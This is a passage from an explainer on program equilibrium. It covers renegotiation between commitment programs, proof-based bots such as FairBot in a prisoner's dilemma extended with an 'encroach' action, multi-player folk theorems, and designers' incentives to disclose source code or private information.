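DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a renegotiation step to whatever program a designer already wants to use, which they call her default program. The new program works as follows:

1. Check that the opponent's program also renegotiates.
2. Work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out.
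4. Otherwise, play as the default program would.

In the scheduling game, both programs could propose Slot 3 whenever their defaults clash, which would give each designer 1 instead of 0. A designer loses nothing by adding this step as long as no opponent treats her program worse for having it. Under similar assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players always do at least as well with programs that guarantee them the payoff from the efficient outcome that is worst for them. Slots 1 and 2 are the efficient outcomes here, so each player can be sure of at least 1.

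However, renegotiation also makes it safer to insist. Suppose each designer either always insists on her own favourite slot or always accepts the other's, and the other designer insists with probability q. Without renegotiation, insisting earns 3(1−q) and accepting earns q. In the symmetric equilibrium, each designer insists with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of 0.75. With renegotiation, accepting always earns 1 and insisting earns 3(1−q) + q = 3−2q, which is at least 1, so neither designer loses by insisting. If both insist, they get 1 each, which is more than 0.75 but less than the 2 each they would get on average from a fair draw between Slots 1 and 2.

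The first step also brings back some of CliqueBot's brittleness, because the programs have to recognise each other's renegotiation code. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a program can verify whether another follows a particular template, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future work. They also prove that the guaranteed payoff cannot be raised in general. Players with conflicting interests may do no better than this guarantee, even if their programs renegotiate repeatedly.

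### More actions and more players

Proofs can be hard to use even when both designers rank the outcomes in the same way. Critch and colleagues add a third action to the prisoner's dilemma, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column encroaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
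| **Row encroaches** | 4, −2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Encroaching earns the most whatever the other player does, so without open code both players encroach and get 0. A sensible program would first look for a proof of mutual cooperation. If it found none, it would look for a proof of mutual defection, and it would encroach only if that failed too. Critch and colleagues want such a program to cooperate with bounded FairBot. They also want it to reach mutual defection with a program that defects if it proves that its opponent will defect and encroaches otherwise.

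They leave building it as an open problem. This is difficult because the program defects only after its search for a proof of mutual cooperation fails. An opponent trying to prove that the program will defect must therefore account for a failed proof search, as bounded PrudentBot must.

Tennenholtz's folk theorem still holds with more than two players. Each program compares its text with every other player's program in turn, and at the first mismatch it joins in punishing that player. This deters any one designer from switching programs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it deters two who switch together. Kalai and colleagues explain that their theorem also extends to more than two players if the punishers can coordinate their random choices.

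The natural group version of FairBot cooperates if it proves that everyone else will. Löb's theorem still shows that these programs cooperate with one another, but a single DefectBot makes them all defect. Suppose instead that three designers each submit a more forgiving program, which cooperates if it proves that at least one of the other two will. If one designer switches to DefectBot, the other two programs still cooperate, and she benefits without contributing. Each designer would like to be the one who switches, so they face a bargaining problem again.

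### Would designers choose to disclose their code?

The rules so far have required every designer to disclose, but Kalai and colleagues also let a player keep her choice private. The other side's program can then detect that she has made no commitment, but not which action she will take.

In one example, two divorcing spouses face a prisoner's dilemma. Each can act alone or hire a lawyer whose type other lawyers know. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse who acts alone. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the other spouse hires one too. A conditional cooperator in this game benefits from letting the other side read its strategy, because the other side treats a hidden strategy like defection.

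In the scheduling game, whether a designer wants to reveal their code depends on what the program does. If it always insists on Slot 1, the designer wants the opponent to know, because the opponent can give way to that demand only if it can see it. If the program would give way, the designer has reason to hide this, because an opponent that finds out will insist on its preferred slot.

Disclosure can also expose errors in a proof checker or reveal trade secrets. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical for agents.

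A designer's choice of program can also reveal what she knows. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of three places, and two people must both be there to dig it up. Each lives at one of the places and knows whether the treasure is there, but they can't talk. Without commitments, they find it at most two thirds of the time. With commitments, each can choose between a stubborn program, which stays at home, and a flexible one, which goes to the other's home if the other program is stubborn and to the third place otherwise. If each submits the stubborn program only when the treasure is at her own home, they always find it.

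These two players both want the information to be shared, but opponents often don't. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention two sides that could avoid a war over territory by holding a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. To set those chances, they need to know how strong each side is, but a side that reveals a weakness first may invite an attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study programs that reveal private information only under certain conditions, such as the other side revealing its own. They prove a folk theorem that gives conditions under which players can, without a mediator, reach an outcome that remains efficient once everyone's information is known.

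"I will disclose if you will" is circular in the same way as FairBot's rule, and Löb's theorem resolves both. If each program discloses if it finds a proof that the other will, both disclose. But the proof covers only what the programs do. Each side's strength is a fact outside the program, so its designer has to supply the figure, and reading her code does not show whether it is true.
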